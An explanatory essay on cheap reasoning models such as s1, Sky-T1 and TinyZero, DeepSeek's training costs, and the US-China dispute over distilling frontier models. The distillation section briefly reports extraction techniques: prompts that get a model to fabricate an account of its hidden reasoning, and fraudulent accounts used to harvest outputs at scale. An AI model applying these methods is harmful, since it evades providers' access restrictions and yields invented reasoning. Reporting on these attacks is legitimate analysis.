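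In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 18 reinforcement-learning runs on models that almost never wrote the word "wait". Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. When developers fine-tuned such models on reasoning traces instead, 13 of 14 began writing it. A model can therefore improve a great deal without the visible hesitation that made the "aha moment" famous, and distillation can give a model a habit it did not have before.

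### Whether Qwen had seen the tests

Qwen2.5 may also have scored highly because it had seen some of the test problems during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether they could complete the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics, did so for 54.6% of MATH500, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. The general Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH500 and four of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. None of the three completed any problem from AIME 2025, which appeared after their release.

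Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter model behind Sky-T1 and s1, but it belongs to the same series and may well have been trained on the same problems. The s1 team removed training questions that overlapped with its tests, but it could not remove them from Alibaba's pretraining data. Contamination would also inflate the starting model's scores, so it would distort comparisons with o1-preview more than the measured gains from fine-tuning, unless fine-tuning makes memorised answers easier to recall.

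Without budget forcing, s1 fell from 50.0% on AIME 2024 to 26.7% on AIME 2025. Memorised problems in the starting model may explain part of this drop but can't explain all of it, because s1.1, which has the same starting model and training questions, fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. Chance and weaker training traces may also have contributed.

### Whether reinforcement learning can add new ability

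Wu and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that training only brings out abilities a model already has. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. When rewarded for correct answers, the model exceeded its previous ceiling. Random rewards, which had improved its score on MATH500, gave no reliable benefit.

Researchers usually test whether training added new ability by giving the starting model many tries at each problem. If any of 256 answers is right, they count the problem as one the model could already solve. By this standard, ordinary reinforcement learning often adds no new ability in mathematics. It makes correct answers more frequent, but the starting model solves as many problems when both get enough tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models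 after ordinary reinforcement learning solved slightly fewer problems in 256 tries, on average, than their starting models. The paper's own method arranges training around the limit of what the starting model can solve, to try to extend that limit.

The clearest recent counter-example comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that require several rounds of tool use. The trained model's lead over its starting model grew as both were given more tries, so it was solving tasks that the starting model could not. Fine-tuning on the same data instead reduced the range of tasks the model could solve.

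Reinforcement learning can add ability, but TinyZero is weak evidence of it. Qwen already had the useful habits, and the training probably made them more frequent and better suited to one puzzle. Pan cautioned that the team had validated the result only on Countdown, not on reasoning in general. For $30, the team got a small model that plays a number game fairly well, and other researchers got a cheap way to study the method.

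### Later tests of budget forcing

Budget forcing accounts for two of the 17 problems that s1 solved on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 it added three correct answers, raising the score from 26.7% to 36.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that the gains level off after about six interventions and that the model can get stuck repeating itself. In their tests of s1.1, adding "Wait" once or twice did not change its score on either exam.

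The s1 paper plots accuracy rising as the model writes more, as OpenAI had done for o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of this rise comes from cutting answers short. A model that must answer after 500 tokens does badly, and it improves as the limit approaches the length it would have used anyway. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct shows the same pattern without any training on reasoning traces.

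Adding "Wait" had much less effect in Wu's analysis. Most of s1's answers stayed the same, but on a few problems it switched back and forth between answers. Of two problems, it solved only one after the first "Wait" and only the other after the second. Its score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, and someone who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

Work from 2026 supports this. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested budget forcing on two small distilled versions of R1. It helped for a few rounds, then accuracy fell and the text became repetitive. Results were more stable when the model could look back only at its first attempt and the shortest of its later ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which calls s1 "our model", still presents budget forcing as a way to turn more computing into better answers.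 But when *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested the newer Qwen3.5-4B, adding "Wait" up to four times made answers about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens longer on average, while accuracy on AIME and GPQA Diamond stopped rising once the limit reached about 16,000 tokens.

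## How the figures were read after DeepSeek-R1

In early 2025, people mostly read the prices of Sky-T1, s1 and TinyZero alongside a larger but equally surprising figure, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, the pretrained model under R1. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of turning V3 into R1, $294,000, until September 2025, so most of the argument about cheap reasoning models took place before anyone outside the company knew it.

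### DeepSeek's own figures

The V3 figure, like Sky-T1's $450, covers only the final training run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining makes up about 96% of the total. DeepSeek states in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

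The number of GPU-hours for V3 is plausible. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.3 million GPU-hours at the chip speed assumed above for Qwen2.5. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is 11 times as many as V3, but Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for each token.

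The same rule of thumb gave 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining the Qwen model that the $450 Sky-T1 run and the $20 s1 run started from. Pretraining this model, which was free to download, therefore probably took about as much computing as pretraining V3.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek released with the version of its paper in the journal *Nature*, breaks down the $294,000:

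| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero (about 198 hours on 512 chips) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 (about 80 hours on 512 chips) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1's cost should include R1-Zero's because DeepSeek built R1's first fine-tuning set from solutions generated by R1-Zero. Many news reports attributed the whole $294,000 to the 80-hour run, which would imply a rental price of $7.18 per GPU-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made a different mistake in its summary, which says that DeepSeek "made the market-shaking LLM for $300,000" and leaves out the cost of V3. The two final-run costs total about $5.9 million, which still excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and the pay of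 the people who rewrote and checked reasoning traces.

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a worldwide sell-off of technology stocks, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The V3 cost figure had already been public for a month, and R1 presumably made investors notice it.

### Reasoning as a commodity

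Some journalists concluded that the large AI companies had lost their protection against competitors, which investors call a moat. In the story on s1 that Bailey reproduced, TechCrunch asked "Where's the moat" if someone could closely replicate a multi-million-dollar model for very little money. Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* described language models as "a commodity tool". Windows Central wrote that DeepSeek's success made commitments such as Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, seem counterproductive. The Independent's headline credited TinyZero with replicating DeepSeek's AI for $30, although the team's claim covered only one number game.

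The commodity argument only requires the cheap model to be nearly as good as the expensive one. A company that spends heavily on a model has to earn the money back while the model is ahead. If competitors can offer something almost as good within months, the company can't charge much more than they do.

By July 2026, DW was reporting that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 to 2% wasn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. His percentages sound rhetorical rather than measured. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By that estimate, most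 new adaptations start from Qwen models, as Sky-T1, s1 and TinyZero did.

However, the companies putting pressure on American prices, Moonshot and Alibaba, pretrain large models of their own, unlike a university group with $50. Their success is evidence that well-funded competitors can keep up, which nobody could have inferred from the rental price of s1's training run. A cheap training run also doesn't make the finished model cheap to use, and Gizmodo expected the cost of answering users' questions to stay high. It also reported the defence that, even if models become commodities, OpenAI would make its money from the products built on them, such as ChatGPT, which already had more than 300 million weekly users.

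### Copying and the cost of the frontier

TechCrunch suggested that the large companies' investment might still be necessary, because distillation is a good way to re-create a model's abilities cheaply but "doesn't create new AI models vastly better than what's available today". Gizmodo compared a distilled model to a JPEG, a compressed photograph that looks good but has lost some detail. s1 fit this account, since it scored well below the full o1 and R1.

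Some researchers who use distillation share the concern. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a Shanghai Jiao Tong University project from November 2024, two months before Sky-T1. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

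The White House made a similar argument in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign copies of American models lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

This describes s1 better than it describes a large company that distils. The s1 team stopped after fine-tuning. A company with more computing power can fine-tune on a teacher's traces and then continue with reinforcement learning, which doesn't involve copying a teacher. DeepSeek did this with its own models when it fine-tuned V3 on solutions from R1-Zero and then trained the result further to make R1. Kimi K3 may be another example. US agencies say Moonshot trained it on data from Claude Fable 5, and DW reported that it matches or surpasses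 Claude in some tests. If both are right, distillation did not keep the student below its teacher on every test.

The claim that frontier spending would remain necessary has held up better. When s1 appeared, Meta, Google and Microsoft were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure during 2025. In November 2026 the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two governments would have little reason to fight over chips if distillation had removed the need for large amounts of computing.

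### Amodei's "crossover point"

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that training models to reason was cheap mainly because it was new. Models improve steadily as companies spend more on training them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Companies had been increasing their spending on pretraining for years, but they had only just begun using reinforcement learning for reasoning. At that early stage, he wrote, "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains."

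For a while, any company with a strong pretrained model could afford to train it to reason well. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised spending on the reasoning stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

Amodei guessed that making R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap", and eight months later DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000, which proved him right. The company's tables also show how new the reasoning stage was. After pretraining V3 and extending the length of text it could handle, DeepSeek used only 5,000 GPU-hours for the rest of its training. R1's reasoning stage took 147,000, which was 29 times as many but only about 5% of V3's total GPU-hours.

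Amodei also thought V3's price was less remarkable than it looked. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones from a year earlier should cost a quarter as much.
- V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which accounts for another factor of two.
- A price eight times lower would therefore be normal progress.

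Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. But the fourfold rate and the factor of two are Amodei's guesses, so the calculation shows only that V3 could have been on trend. Amodei added that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, far more than it needed for one $5.6 million run.

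Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded instead that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's chief executive gave Amodei's position some support in an interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, saying that money had never been the company's problem but bans on chip shipments were.

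The leading American companies publish little about their spending on the reasoning stage, and nothing as detailed as DeepSeek's table, so it is hard to check whether that spending grew as Amodei predicted. His other prediction, that good reasoning models would soon be beyond the reach of most companies, looks weaker, because Moonshot was still close to the frontier eighteen months later. Moonshot may have increased its spending along with everyone else, or it may have kept up while spending less by using distillation. Amodei's essay is little help in deciding which, since he explicitly takes no position in it on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

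### The dispute over distillation

The s1 team did not clearly have permission to use its teacher model, Gemini Flash Thinking. Google offered free access with daily limits, but its terms barred customers from using the service to "develop models that compete with" its own, as The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour* pointed out. TechCrunch described a narrower ban on reverse-engineering Google's models to develop competing services. A free research model is hardly a competing service, though it might count as a competing model. Both outlets asked Google for comment.

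Sky-T1 raises a similar question, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote its traces and OpenAI also restricts using its models' output to develop competing models. TinyZero avoids this question because it was trained without a teacher model.

Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning. OpenAI showed users only o1's final answers, while Google's model and R1 also displayed their reasoning, which the s1 team needed. People have since tried to get around hidden reasoning with prompts that get a model to answer first and then make up an account of how it got there, according to US agencies cited in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

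By the time s1 appeared, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly collecting its models' output. Gizmodo found this ironic, since OpenAI had trained its own models on text taken from the web without permission. DeepSeek said in September 2025 that R1's success did not depend on training on competitors' output. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic said the same month that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba too, according to Caixin Global (2026).

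The US government took up the complaint, first in Kratsios's April memo (covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) and then in a security advisory on 8 September. In the advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

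The advisory lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates don't fit. The list includes GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September. Neither existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January, or even by the end of the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek updated both of its models later in 2025, which may explain some of the other late entries. The list doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is poor evidence about the January version of R1, which moved the markets.

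The agencies also call the $5.6 million "misleading" because it excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation. That cost is probably small. Ten billion tokens at an assumed $10 per million would cost $100,000, less than 2% of the V3 figure. Such data would mainly save a company the expense of developing the teacher model. Distillation could explain why V3 was so good for its size, but not why it needed so few GPU-hours, which follows from the number of training tokens and active parameters.

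Nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress overall. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The millions of exchanges don't show how much distillation helped, because the amount of data is a poor guide to its effect, as the s1 team had found with its own traces.

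When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. According to AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Sequoia writes that Western labs use Chinese models as teachers.

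Much of the American industry agrees that distillation itself is ordinary. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. Kratsios made a similar distinction in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), praising "legitimate AI distillation" and condemning large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing technology. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither Chinese nor American law defines distillation well enough to support a lawsuit, and that this was why American companies had chosen to lobby.

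It would be hard to distinguish attacks from research by scale alone. One of the attacks that Google reported in February 2026 involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. A year earlier, the s1 team had collected 59,029 traces from a Gemini model, then named the model in its paper and published the data.
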